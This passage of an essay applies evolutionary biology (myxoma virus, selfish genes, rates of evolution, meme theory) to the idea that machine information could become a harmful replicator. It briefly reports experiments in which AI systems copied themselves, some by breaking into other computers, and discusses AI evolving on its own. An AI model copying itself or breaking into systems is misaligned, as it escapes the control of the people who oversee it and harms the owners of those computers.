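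Bull later became a sharp critic of the conclusions that people drew from such work. In their 2003 paper, he and the biologist Dieter Ebert point out that the 1991 experiment compared two extremes, purely vertical transmission and a great deal of horizontal transmission. In the 1999 experiment, the difference in virulence was small given how strong the selection was, and it appeared only after the researchers had removed a lot of variation between measurements. Ebert and Bull accept that vertical transmission favours milder parasites, but they doubt that a modest change in the amount of horizontal transmission would alter virulence quickly enough to matter for public health.

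Most other experiments have found an effect in the same direction. Cressler and colleagues count the effect of vertical transmission among the best-supported predictions in the field, and *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus* reports it in cucumber mosaic virus, which infects the small weed *Arabidopsis*. *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* reports an exception. Phages (viruses of bacteria) that had evolved with horizontal transmission did not detectably slow the growth of newly infected bacteria, while those from three other treatments slowed it more than the original phage did.

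Results are more consistent when the experimenter transmits the parasite. In serial passage experiments, researchers move a parasite from one animal to the next, often by syringe, however ill the animals are. Virulence usually rises within weeks or months. Ebert and Bull mention a case in which it rose even though the researchers were selecting for lower virulence. The parasites that evolve this way are often worse at spreading naturally, which they no longer need to do, just as Spiegelman's RNA no longer needed its genes once he supplied the enzyme. If people or machines keep copying something regardless of what it does to its hosts, they remove the same limit on harm.

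People can also make harm itself a disadvantage to the replicator. The diphtheria bacterium comes in a harmless form and a form that makes a toxin, which inflames the throat and probably helps the bacterium spread. The vaccine makes people immune to the toxin but not to the bacterium, so the toxin loses its use. The toxic form became rarer after mass vaccination and more common again where vaccination lapsed. Ebert and Bull (2003) argue that targeting harm directly in this way is more promising than trying to reduce it by limiting transmission.

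### Myxoma virus in rabbits

The best-known field case began in 1950, when Australian scientists released myxoma virus to control pest rabbits. The virus causes a mild skin growth in its natural host, a South American relative of the rabbit, but it is deadly to European rabbits. It killed tens if not hundreds of millions of rabbits within months, according to Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022) in *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*. The original strain killed 99.8 per cent of the rabbits it infected, usually in 10 to 12 days.

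Mosquitoes and fleas carry myxoma virus on their mouthparts from the skin of one rabbit to another. A rabbit that lives longer with infectious skin gives them more chances to pick up the virus. According to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, slightly milder strains, which killed 90 to 99 per cent of infected rabbits, had become dominant within two years, even though people were still releasing virulent ones.

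Virulence fell only a little further. Most of the strains that researchers collected between 1951 and 1980 killed 60 to 95 per cent of laboratory rabbits, which survived for an average of 17 to 28 days. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains that much milder strains did badly because the rabbits' immune systems could control them. Something similar happened in Europe after a French landowner infected two wild rabbits with a separate strain in 1952.

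Wild rabbits evolved resistance in the meantime, and the virus later became more dangerous again. Kerr and colleagues infected a susceptible laboratory breed with five strains from around 2012, and three strains killed every rabbit they infected. Rabbits often died of immune collapse, with bacteria throughout their organs and few of the usual swellings. Wild rabbits may suffer less from these strains than laboratory rabbits. A 1993 strain that had killed susceptible rabbits in about 12 days took about 16 days on average to kill rabbits of a partly resistant breed.

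Myxoma supports the prediction that an intermediate level of virulence can spread best, and shows how high that level can be. But the early decline in its virulence is weaker evidence about ordinary diseases. In 2003, Ebert and Bull objected that people had chosen an exceptionally lethal strain and put it into an animal that was not its natural host. Selection against such an extreme virus is a poor guide to what happens within the normal range of virulence.

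### Selfish genetic elements

Some replicators, called selfish genetic elements, harm their carriers from inside the genome. They include stretches of DNA that spread by breaking the usual rules of inheritance. A gene on only one of a pair of chromosomes normally goes to half of the offspring. The *t* haplotype, a section of chromosome in house mice, disables sperm that lack it, so a male with one copy passes it to 90 per cent or more of his offspring, while a female with one copy still passes it to half of hers.

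Averaged over the two sexes, a *t* haplotype reaches 70 per cent of its carriers' offspring, which is 1.4 times the normal share. Even if carriers had a quarter fewer offspring than other mice, it would still spread while rare, because 1.4 × 0.75 is 1.05, which is above 1. It does not take over completely because mice with two copies become more common as it spreads, and these mice usually die as embryos or, if male, are sterile.

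The *t* haplotype passes only from parent to offspring and still harms its hosts, so vertical transmission is not a complete safeguard. The argument that vertical transmission limits harm assumes that a replicator can gain only if its host has more offspring. But an element that gets into more than its fair share of the offspring can spread even while it harms its host.

Other selfish elements include transposons, which copy themselves to new places within a genome, and plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Frank (1996), in *Models of Parasite Virulence*, describes transposons as both selfish and self-restrained, since they spread like parasites inside the host but exploit it sparingly. Plasmids show similar restraint. Transferring them uses energy and exposes the cell to certain viruses, but Huisman and colleagues report that most plasmids switch on their transfer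 genes in only one cell in a thousand to one in a million. Many plasmids also carry genes for antibiotic resistance, which can save the host's life.

However, nothing guarantees that a replicator will stay harmless enough for its hosts to survive. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London built a genetic element that copies itself into the matching chromosome of a malaria mosquito, so that nearly all the offspring inherit it. The element disrupts a gene that females need, and females with two copies are sterile. When the researchers released it into two caged populations, it spread to every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations, and both populations collapsed. The researchers designed the element to spread this way, and the cages were small and closed, but the experiment shows that selection can spread a replicator until both it and its hosts are extinct.

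### How often parasites drive hosts extinct

Selection can't act on future consequences, so no parasite evolves restraint in order to save its host species. Hosts usually survive because transmission fails as they become rare. In the standard model, R0, the average number of new infections one infection causes when everyone is susceptible, is proportional to population size. If R0 is 3 at the normal population size, each infection causes fewer than one new infection on average once fewer than a third of that number are left to infect. The epidemic then shrinks, usually leaving survivors.

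In 2005, Francisco de Castro and Benjamin Bolker reviewed how this protection can fail. The cases in the literature most often involved populations that were already small, where an epidemic can kill the last few animals before it fades, and parasites with a reservoir, another host species that keeps the infection going. A parasite can also persist if contact between hosts does not fall with their numbers, as with a sexually transmitted disease among animals that keep finding mates.

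Maclear's rat had both of the main disadvantages. It lived only on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, and it vanished within about a decade after black rats arrived by ship in 1899. In 2008, researchers tested museum specimens for a blood parasite that black rats could carry and survive. They found it in some of the native rats collected after the black rats arrived, but in none collected before.

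Disease seems to contribute to extinction only rarely. In 2006, Katherine Smith, Dov Sax and Kevin Lafferty examined records of 833 plants and animals known to have died out since 1500. The records listed disease as a contributing cause for at most 33 of them, or less than 4 per cent. The researchers warned that the evidence was poor, especially for older extinctions. The records may miss some cases, because a species can disappear without anyone examining a sick individual.

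The fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, usually called chytrid, infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians, disturbs the balance of salts in their blood, and can stop the heart. In 2019, the Australian ecologist Ben Scheele and his colleagues concluded in *Science* that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of them presumed extinct. If those 90 are extinct, this one fungus has contributed to nearly three times as many extinctions as had previously been linked to all diseases in all plants and animals.

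Max Lambert and colleagues challenged the figures in the same journal in 2020. They accepted that the disease was serious but argued that the data and methods were too weak to establish which species it had affected or how many. Many of the declines happened before scientists identified the fungus in 1998, so researchers had to infer its role afterwards. Scheele's group replied that the critics had taken too narrow a view of the evidence and stood by the figure of 501.

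The number of extinctions is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that the fungus can eliminate local populations. Biologists had surveyed the amphibians at El Copé in Panama before the fungus arrived in 2004, and about 40 per cent of the species disappeared from the site afterwards. Chytrid can eliminate one frog species and still have hosts, because it infects hundreds of species and some of them, such as the American bullfrog, often carry it without falling ill.

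Judging by the known extinctions, parasites rarely kill off their host species, but this is not a law, and it is little protection for individual hosts. Myxoma killed most of the rabbits it infected for decades without wiping out the species. The record also covers only extinctions that people have noticed, and the causes of most earlier ones are unknown.

Eight billion people are not a small population, so the exception to worry about with a machine replicator is the reservoir, a second host in which the replicator can persist. Machines that could build, power and repair themselves would be such a host. The replicator could then continue without people, as the chytrid fungus continues in bullfrogs after other frogs have gone.

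## What follows when a replicator evolves faster than its host

Most microbes evolve far faster than the animals they infect. A bacterium that divides every half hour goes through more than 400,000 generations in the 25 years of one human generation, yet large, slow-breeding animals have survived. This is a problem for Blackmore's second premise, that machine information will evolve faster than people can respond, because a difference in speed doesn't doom the slower side by itself. The danger depends on how much the faster replicator changes what its host needs to survive, and on whether the host can respond in ways other than evolving.

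### How biologists measure the speed of evolution

Biologists use two main units. A trait changes at one darwin if its average size grows or shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.718) in a million years. If the average is x₁ at first and x₂ after t million years, the rate in darwins is

(ln x₂ − ln x₁) / t.

One haldane is a change of one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) per generation, so the unit accounts for how much individuals differ and how quickly they breed. According to *Size Reduction in Early European Domestic Cattle*, Neolithic cattle shrank at about 0.0028 haldanes. At that rate, with seven years to a generation, average size would take about 2,500 years to fall by one standard deviation.

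The choice of unit can change how two rates compare. Suppose the standard deviation of height in a population is 4 per cent of its average, and for weight it is 20 per cent. If both averages rise by 4 per cent in a generation, the rates are equal in darwins, but height has changed at 1 haldane and weight at 0.2.

The time between measurements can matter even more. Suppose the average beak in a finch population grows by 3 per cent in a year of drought, then shrinks until it is only 1 per cent above its original size ten years after the start. The rate is about 29,600 darwins over the first year and about 1,000 over the whole decade. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault 2012) explains why rates generally look faster over shorter intervals. Over a long period, increases and decreases cancel out and many traits stop changing once they work well, but the net change is still divided by the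 full number of years.

Perreault found that human artefacts also appear to change faster when the change is measured over shorter intervals. This may partly explain why technology seems to speed up towards the present, since archaeologists tend to measure recent changes over shorter intervals than ancient ones. A claim that technology evolves a thousand times faster than genes therefore means little unless both rates are measured over the same length of time.

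### Two measurements of culture

Perreault compared the pace of change in culture and biology using 573 rates for artefacts and 503 for animals. The artefacts included arrowheads, pots, clay pipes and houses, mostly from North America, and he used only simple measurements such as length and thickness. The animal rates came from living and fossil populations, excluding laboratory populations and those that people had disturbed. For each group, he fitted a line relating the rate of change to the interval over which it was measured, so that he could compare the two groups over the same period.

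Over about a month, the typical change was 1 per cent in both groups. Over a year, it was about 1.5 per cent in animals and 2.2 per cent in artefacts, so culture was about 50 per cent faster. Over a thousand years, animals changed by about 6 per cent and artefacts by 42 per cent. Over a human generation, which he took as 20 years, artefacts also changed more than he would expect of an animal that breeds as slowly as people do. He may have missed the fastest cultural changes, because archaeologists often can't tell a community that quickly changed its pottery from a new community that brought its own.

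In 2020, Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues at Imperial College London reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* describes their data:

- 17,094 songs from the American charts between 1960 and 2010
- 2,210 car models sold in the United States between 1950 and 2010
- 2,203 novels published between 1840 and 1890
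- 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal* between 1960 and 2008

One study tracked scores of cultural traits, such as loud guitars in songs, engine power in cars, and the English aristocracy as a topic in novels. It compared their rates of change, in haldanes, with those of Darwin's finches, two moths and a snail. The cultural traits and the animals changed at about the same pace.

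Leroi's explanation is that "the songs change but the music kind of stays the same". Audiences like what is familiar, and producers try to give it to them. Guitar rock goes out of fashion, sounds fresh again a few years later, and returns to the charts. Cosmos' *Modern culture actually isn't evolving that quickly* quotes the group's view that "some constraining force" explains why so much of modern culture changes little in the long term.

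The two results conflict less than they seem to. Perreault used a broad sample of animals, whereas the Imperial group used animals that biologists had studied hoping to see them evolve. Artefacts change about three times as fast as typical animals over 50 years by Perreault's fitted lines, and the Imperial data cover roughly that period. His animal rates ranged from 0.003 to nearly 300,000 darwins, so an unusually fast animal could easily evolve three times as fast as a typical one. The units may also contribute to the difference, because songs in any one year vary a great deal, and the same shift in the average is smaller in haldanes when the variation is large. The Imperial group attributed the difference to methods and the choice of animals.

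Blackmore's premise hardly depends on which of them is right. The hosts of culture are people, and neither study measured human genes. The moths in the Imperial comparison usually breed once a year, so a culture that changes only as fast as they do still changes much faster than a species like ours, with generations of 25 years. However, neither study covered software. Perreault says it is unclear whether his findings extend to modern information technology, and the Imperial group accepts that some technologies may evolve faster than organisms do.

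### Chasing a moving target

*Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) describes biologists' standard model of a population that has to keep evolving because its surroundings keep changing. A trait has one best value, and individuals leave fewer offspring the further they are from it. The best value moves by a fixed amount, k, in the same direction every generation. At first, the population hardly responds, because nearly everyone is still close to the best value and selection is weak. Selection strengthens as the population falls behind, until the population evolves as fast as the best value moves and follows it at a constant distance.

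To find that distance, let ω² be the width of the fitness peak, which is large if being some way off the best value costs little. Let σp² be the total variance of the trait, and σg² the part of the variance that offspring inherit. In each generation, the population's average moves towards the target by σg² × lag / (ω² + σp²). The lag stops growing when this movement equals k, so

lag = k(ω² + σp²) / σg².

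If k = 0.05, ω² = 20, σp² = 1 and σg² = 0.5, the lag is 0.05 × (20 + 1) / 0.5, or 2.1 standard deviations. Doubling k to 0.1 doubles the lag to 4.2.

Doubling the lag from 2.1 to 4.2 increases the loss of offspring from 10 per cent to 34 per cent. This is because, with the usual bell-shaped fitness peak, a lag multiplies the average number of surviving offspring by exp(−lag² / 2(ω² + σp²)). Suppose that individuals would leave an average of 1.4 surviving offspring if the population were centred on the target. At k = 0.05, where the lag is 2.1, they leave 1.26 and the population can grow. At k = 0.1, where the lag is 4.2, they leave only 0.92 and the population halves about every eight generations.

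Somewhere between those speeds is a critical rate at which the population only just replaces itself. If R is the average number of surviving offspring when the population is on target, the critical rate is

k_crit = σg² √(2 ln R / (ω² + σp²)).

With R = 1.4, this comes to about 0.09. *Dynamics of lineages in adaptation to a gradual environmental change* (2021) describes the same threshold, above which the lag becomes too large for the population to persist. Kopp and Matuszewski point out that the population usually still has plenty of inherited variation when the decline begins. It dies out because even its best-adapted members are too far from the target. As it shrinks, it loses variation, so it evolves more slowly and falls further behind. After a single sudden change, by contrast, a population can shrink for a while and still recover, because the target has stopped moving.

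Gentle selection can be more dangerous than harsh selection. If ω² is 100 instead of 20, being slightly off target harms individuals much less, so the population falls far behind the target before selection is strong enough for it to keep pace. At k = 0.05, the lag becomes 10.1, and the population loses 40 per cent of its offspring instead of 10 per cent. Populations under weak selection tend to have more inherited variation, which can offset this. Very harsh selection is also bad, because it kills too many individuals even when the average is on target.

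Real populations seem able to sustain only fairly slow evolution. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* (Pagel, Gardner and Meade, 2025) simulated nearly 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals, using values for heritability and mutation from the ranges found in nature. Only 5.1 per cent of the populations kept up with a moving target for the full 240,000 generations, and half died out within 141 generations, even though the simulation favoured survival by restoring every population to full size after each generation. The survivors typically evolved by about 3 per cent of a standard deviation per generation, or 2 per cent after the researchers corrected for the survivors' unusually large supply of new mutations.

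Pagel and colleagues conclude that most species can sustain evolutionary change of no more than 2 to 4 per cent of a standard deviation per generation. At that rate, people would need 25 to 50 generations, or roughly 600 to 1,250 years, to change by one standard deviation. Faster evolution is possible for a short time, but with heavy loss of life. Kopp and Matuszewski cite a drought in which the average beak size of Darwin's finches increased by 0.66 standard deviations while 85 per cent of the birds died. Human genetic evolution is therefore too slow to keep up with a technology that changes within decades.

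Pagel and colleagues warn that a steady rate of change can hide the fact that a population is falling further behind, and that extinction may then come abruptly. *Failure of the fittest* (2026) describes another kind of sudden collapse, in which a finite asexual population loses its best-adapted variant.

But k is the speed at which the host's needs change, which can be quite different from the speed at which a replicator evolves. New songs enter the charts every week without changing what listeners need, whereas a virus that changes its surface proteins makes its host's existing defences less useful. To apply the model to machines, we would have to show that their evolution keeps changing what people need to survive, and keeps doing so in a direction that people find hard to follow. Blackmore's comparison of evolutionary speeds doesn't show this.

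### Adapting within a lifetime

Slow-breeding animals survive fast-evolving microbes largely because their bodies can adapt without waiting for the next generation. A vertebrate makes an enormous variety of white blood cells with slightly differently shaped receptors. When a microbe gets in, the cells whose receptors happen to bind to it multiply. Some of these cells also mutate their antibody genes as they divide, and the ones that bind more tightly multiply further. The cells therefore evolve by natural selection, with each round taking hours or days, inside an animal that may take decades to reproduce. The improved cells die with the animal, but some can protect it for years.

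Plasticity is an individual's ability to adjust to its surroundings without any change in the genes it passes on. Kopp and Matuszewski report that plasticity in effect slows the target in the moving-optimum model. If individuals can make half of each adjustment themselves, evolution has to supply only the other half. The example population that was dying out at k = 0.1 would then evolve as if k were 0.05, and could grow again. The immune system isn't quite the same as the plasticity in this model, which concerns traits such as body size, but it helps for the same reason.

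Such adjustments may still fall short. Great tits in the Netherlands lay earlier in warm springs, which helps them feed their chicks when caterpillars are most abundant. In a study described by Kopp and Matuszewski, Gienapp and colleagues projected that the birds would increasingly miss the caterpillar peak as the climate warmed. Even in a mild scenario, genetic change would have to make up the rest of the shift at close to the fastest rate the birds could sustain. Plasticity can also reduce an organism's fitness, and a strong response to an unreliable signal can do more harm than no response.

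Immune systems have similar weaknesses. A first response to an unfamiliar microbe commonly takes a week or two, about as long as the original myxoma strain took to kill a rabbit. HIV infects the cells that coordinate the response, and some immune systems attack the body they belong to. Vertebrates also inherited their defences from ancestors that had lived with microbes for hundreds of millions of years. The success of immunity against microbes is therefore weak evidence that people will have a ready defence against a new kind of replicator.

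### What could play the part of an immune system for people

Perreault concludes that culture lets people adapt over timescales normally open only to short-lived species, while keeping the advantages of a long life. If Blackmore is right about a third replicator, the main defence against it will come from culture, the replicator that produced it.

Individuals can learn very quickly. Someone who reads about a new kind of fraud in the morning can avoid it that afternoon. But a warning has to reach people before the fraud does, and each of them has to believe it. Institutions can act for everyone at once and keep records of what worked, though they often take years. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. That agreement came soon enough to prevent the worst of the damage, but a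 response that took thirteen years would be far too slow against something that spread within days.

Suppose a harmful program doubles its number of copies every day. After 10 days there are about a thousand copies for every one at the start, and after 30 days there are about a billion, if there are enough computers to hold them. The number of copies a defence has to deal with therefore depends on how long people take to respond compared with how long the program takes to double.

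Defensive software comes closest to an immune system. An email filter, for example, can learn from new spam that a few users report and block it for everyone else within hours. Defensive software can also fail in a way that resembles autoimmune disease. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million of the Windows computers it was meant to protect.

If machine information began to evolve by itself, automated defences might be the only ones fast enough to deal with it. Premise 2 would then depend on whether those defences could improve as quickly as the software they were meant to stop. That contest would be much more even than one between software and human genes, but not necessarily safe. A defence that stops most copies favours any variant that gets past it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria, and people would have to trust defences that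 work too quickly for anyone to check each decision.

### Where machine evolution might get its speed

In *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* (PNAS, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the most detailed recent case that machines could evolve quickly. They discuss evolvable AI, meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules or deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. Steels calls the potential speed of such evolution "deeply alarming" in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. The paper gives several reasons to expect it to outpace biological evolution.

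AI systems could inherit acquired traits. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles he built up at work. But when a developer trains an AI model further, the training changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and every copy of those weights includes what the model has learned. *Instrumental succession* draws a similar comparison with the initial training of language models on human writing, through which common habits of speech become part of the model. In that case, though, a machine inherits traits from people, while the argument about evolution requires machines to inherit them from other machines.

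AI systems could also design their own variations. Most genetic mutations are useless or harmful, so natural selection depends on the few that help. A system that can write code could work out which changes are likely to help before trying them. If one random change in a thousand were an improvement, compared with one designed change in ten, designed changes would succeed a hundred times as often. The advantage would shrink if designed changes took longer to make and test. A bacterium can divide in half an hour, whereas training a large model may take months. An AI lineage that had to retrain from scratch in every generation would therefore need far better variations to evolve as fast as bacteria.

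Transferring whole modules could avoid much of that delay. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists adapters, which are small add-ons that alter a model's behaviour, and merges, which combine the weights of several models. Bacteria can similarly pick up a working gene from an unrelated lineage instead of evolving it again. According to Open Forum, Müller and his co-authors think a language model might predict what it needs to survive and copy itself, then find existing code that provides it.

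Each of these would make machines evolve faster than genes, but it is less clear that they would make machines evolve faster than culture, which already has all of them. People pass on what they have learned, improve their tools on purpose, and borrow finished inventions from strangers. Perreault gives much the same reasons for expecting culture to evolve quickly, but artefacts changed only about 50 per cent faster than animals over one year. To evolve faster than culture, machines would have to remove slow human steps from the process, such as deciding what to try, testing it and persuading other people to adopt it.

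### Fast engineering and fast evolution

AI systems are improving quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In March 2026, when the puzzles came out, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50 per cent. On 3 September 2026, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7 per cent under its standard test conditions.

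This measures progress in engineering. The March score belonged to a model from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's competitors, so the gain was not from one model to its descendant. People at both companies decided what to build, trained it and chose which version to release. To measure how fast machines were evolving, researchers would have to follow a population of AI systems and find out how much their inherited traits changed because some variants left more copies than others. A benchmark score can rise rapidly without any evolution in this sense.

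Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in *Reply to Boudry* in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by breaking into other computers, but they add that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". They are concerned that such abilities could allow evolution to begin.

Engineering can advance faster than laws and defences, and it could do people a great deal of harm without any third replicator. But researchers and companies set its pace and can decide to slow down, whereas the fastest-spreading variant in an evolving population can take over without anyone deciding anything.

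## Culture as the one earlier case among humans

Culture is Blackmore's only precedent for a new replicator among humans. If culture is a replicator and harmed the genes that made it possible, machine information might do the same to people. Some researchers deny that ideas are replicators, and others accept that culture evolves but think it has mostly helped human genes.

### Do people copy ideas?

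Blackmore defines a meme as whatever people imitate, so memes exist as long as anybody copies anything. Her definition doesn't establish that people copy ideas accurately enough for ideas to evolve as genes do. In the *Introduction* to a book on the dispute, Aunger complains that many researchers describe the features of memes without having shown that memes exist.

Aunger sets out the difficulties with memes that the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a defender of the idea, listed in 1995. People change ideas a great deal when they pass them on, often on purpose. Ideas blend in a person's mind, whereas genes stay distinct. Different people also come up with the same idea independently, which makes its descent hard to trace. Aunger replies that hardly anyone has tested these claims, and that they may show only that people copy many memes badly.

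There is a limit to how much bad copying selection can make up for. The German chemist Manfred Eigen worked it out in 1971 for molecules at the origin of life. Take a sequence of L units, such as letters or the steps of a recipe, and let u be the chance of an error in each unit every time something copies it. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. Let σ be the best variant's advantage, meaning that it leaves σ times as many copies as the others. It can hold its place only if σ × e^(−uL) is greater than 1, so the maximum length is about

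L = ln σ / u.

If the best variant leaves ten times as many copies as its rivals (σ = 10) and the error rate per unit is 5% (u = 0.05), the limit is 2.303 / 0.05, or about 46 units. In a longer sequence, errors destroy the best variant faster than selection can restore it. Raising σ to 100 only doubles the limit to 92 units, whereas cutting the error rate to a tenth raises it to 460.

RNA viruses fit the formula fairly well. With one error per 10,000 letters and σ at 10, the limit is about 23,000 letters, and most of these viruses have shorter genomes. Coronaviruses have about 30,000 letters, but they have an enzyme that corrects copying errors.

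Applied to culture, the formula implies that if people get one detail in 20 wrong each time they retell a story, selection can't preserve a story of more than about 46 details. But people have handed down epics and boat designs with far more details than that, so either they make fewer errors or something corrects them.

Error rates vary with the method of copying. In *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, Waring and Wood give 11 per cent as a mutation rate for culture. That is the rate per whole message, and it comes from messages that Facebook users copied and reposted. If 89 per cent of copies are perfect, a message needs to leave only about 12 per cent more copies than its variants to persist. Copying text on a computer is therefore well within Eigen's limit, but repeating a story from memory may not be.

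### Sperber's objection and the reply

The French anthropologist Dan Sperber made a deeper objection in 2000. He argued that people mostly don't copy ideas, even when the result looks like a copy. They pick up a few clues and rebuild the idea from what they already know. In true copying, the new item gets its form from the old one. One person's laugh can set off a similar laugh in someone else, but the second laugh isn't a copy, because both people already knew how to laugh.

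Sperber imagined a chain of people who each glimpse the previous person's drawing and reproduce it from memory. A meaningless scribble would soon change beyond recognition, but a five-pointed star drawn without lifting the pen would survive, because people would recognise it and draw a star of their own. He called the forms that people's minds keep returning to "attractors".

His account offers another explanation of why people mistakenly sing "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins thought that children pick up the error because its consonants are easy to hear. But "for the sake of" is also a stock English phrase, and anyone who half-remembers the line might add it without having heard anyone else sing it. In that case the wording spreads because many people make the same mistake independently, and there are no lineages of copies to compete.

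Blackmore partly answers this by distinguishing copying a product from copying the instructions for making it. A cook who ruins a fig pudding can still pass on the recipe intact, so the mistake isn't passed on. People who redraw the star are arguably passing on an instruction in the same way. But someone who had never seen a star would have trouble working out the instruction from a glimpse, which means that much of the information comes from the learner, not the drawing.

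Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, who study cultural evolution, replied to Sperber in 2002. They accepted for the sake of argument that learners rebuild ideas and make many errors, and used mathematical models to show that culture could evolve anyway. Strong attractors can even make culture behave more like genes. Suppose a story has two strong attractors, so that everyone remembers it either as a warning or as a joke. Small errors in the telling then disappear, and the two versions compete as genetic variants would, with selection determining which becomes common.

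Henrich and Boyd also argued that a population can preserve information that its members copy badly, because people learn from more than one source. For example, suppose a learner watches three people perform each step of a task and follows the majority. If each person independently gets a step wrong 5 per cent of the time, at least two are wrong only 0.725 per cent of the time. With σ still at 10, Eigen's limit rises from 46 steps to about 318.

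That correction fails if everyone tends to make the same mistake, as Sperber expects near an attractor. Following the majority also eliminates improvements, because a new technique starts with one person. So cumulative progress needs learners who sometimes copy the most successful person instead of using the most common method. Henrich and Boyd found that when learners do this, useful changes could accumulate even without exact copying.

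*Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* traces the first models of cultural transmission to 1973, three years before Dawkins introduced the word "meme".

The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts even this looser kind of evolution. He thinks people usually combine what they learn from many members of their community with what they find out for themselves (Nejad Kourki, 2025, *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*). A skill learned this way has no identifiable parent, so there is no lineage for selection to act on. Lineages form only in the rare cases where people copy one teacher closely. Sterelny thinks other processes explain most of culture's usefulness, including the way each generation inherits surroundings that earlier generations have altered.

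But selection might not need lineages. In *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) simulated two types of unit that never reproduce. The environment produces the units at random, and every so often all of them die. While they exist, they change the environment so that more of their own type appear later, and the type that does this better can become more common. Papale and colleagues were writing about the origin of life, but a workshop full of fishing nets could also lead apprentices to make nets, even if none of them copied a particular net-maker. The model contains no mutation, so it shows selection among existing types, not the gradual improvement of a design.

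### If culture evolves without replicators

If culture evolves but memes are not replicators, Blackmore loses her precedent, and people have no earlier case in their own history from which to judge the arrival of a new replicator.

She also can no longer argue that culture must be independent of human welfare simply because it is a replicator. In Sperber's account, what spreads depends heavily on the minds that rebuild it, and natural selection on genes shaped those minds. Culture might still escape that influence, but somebody would have to show it case by case.

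Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson deny that cultural variants are replicators, but they accept that some parts of culture reduce people's chances of surviving and having children. Premise 3, that a replicator's spread doesn't depend on human welfare, could therefore be true of some of culture, whatever mechanism spreads it.

Machine information would fit the strict definition of a replicator better than ideas do, because a computer copies a file without understanding it and detects and corrects most errors. If people's need to understand ideas has helped keep culture useful to them, copying by machines would lack that safeguard, and culture's relatively good record would be a poor reason to feel safe about machines.

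### Culture on a leash

In the theory of gene–culture coevolution, genes and culture are two systems of inheritance that affect each other. *Not by Selection Alone* describes the resulting changes as often adaptive but occasionally maladaptive. Researchers disagree over how far culture can go against the interests of genes.

In 1981, Charles Lumsden and the biologist Edward O. Wilson wrote that natural selection on genes acts to "keep culture on a leash". Genes build the brains that learn, so if people kept learning habits that left them with fewer children, genes that made them less likely to learn such habits would spread.

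The leash could be very long, because natural selection can take thousands of years to spread a protective gene. Suppose that a gene variant protects its carriers from a harmful habit, giving them 1 per cent more offspring than other people. If each child inherits one parent's version, the variant takes about 460 generations to go from 1 per cent of the population to half. At 25 years per generation, that is 11,500 years, or roughly the whole history of farming. A harmful habit could come and go many times in that period.

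Richerson and Boyd wrote in 2005 that culture is on a leash, but they compared it to a big, clever dog. In their view, the capacity for culture evolved because it benefited human genes. *Trust and Cooperation* quotes them: "Culture would never have evolved unless it could do things that genes can't." Blackmore groups them with Wilson because both theories make genetic advantage the final test.

That classification leaves out an important difference. Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, point out that Boyd and Richerson's models put no fixed genetic limit on culture. Culture changes people's surroundings, which changes the genes that selection favours, so genes may adapt to culture. Henrich, quoted in *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, goes further and calls cultural evolution the "central force" in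 human genetic evolution.

### Did culture enlarge the brain at people's expense?

The human brain roughly tripled in size during human evolution. It makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest, and its size makes childbirth more dangerous.

Blackmore calls her explanation of how the human brain grew "memetic drive". Once some early humans could imitate, the best imitators picked up the most useful skills and, in her account, became the most attractive mates. Genes for better imitation spread, and the brain grew. But the brain became good at copying whatever was popular, useful or not. She therefore thinks language, art and religion began as something like parasites, although people later benefited from them.

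Waring and Wood also think that culture drove the growth of the brain, but in the models they cite, brains grew because storing and using helpful information was beneficial. The disagreement is therefore over who gained. This is hard to settle because, in either account, people with larger brains must have left more offspring than their neighbours, or the genes for large brains would not have spread. Evidence that good imitators did better than bad ones would support both theories.

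Comparing how whole populations fared would separate the two explanations. If one person stands up at a concert, that person sees better, but if everyone stands, they all have the same view as before and tired legs. If Blackmore is right, brain growth could have been like this, with each generation bearing a greater burden to keep up with its rivals. Populations with larger brains and more culture should then have grown no faster than others in similar surroundings, or died out more often. If culture mainly provided useful skills, these populations should have grown faster and spread into more habitats. Fossils and ancient DNA give some indication of population size and range, but they can't easily separate the effect of culture from that of climate or competition.

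Knowing what early humans copied would also help. Better tools and ways of getting food would favour the idea of mutual benefit, whereas rituals and ornaments that took a lot of time and effort would favour Blackmore's. Unfortunately, the archaeological record shows only part of what people copied, because stone tools survive much better than evidence of songs.

The surviving stone tools are hard to reconcile with Blackmore's account. Waring and Wood write that the earliest known ones are about 3.3 million years old, and that tools then hardly changed for nearly 2 million years. They regard this as the best evidence that genes once limited culture. Yet brains grew considerably during that time. Blackmore could answer that gestures, sounds and social customs were changing instead, but no direct evidence of them survives.

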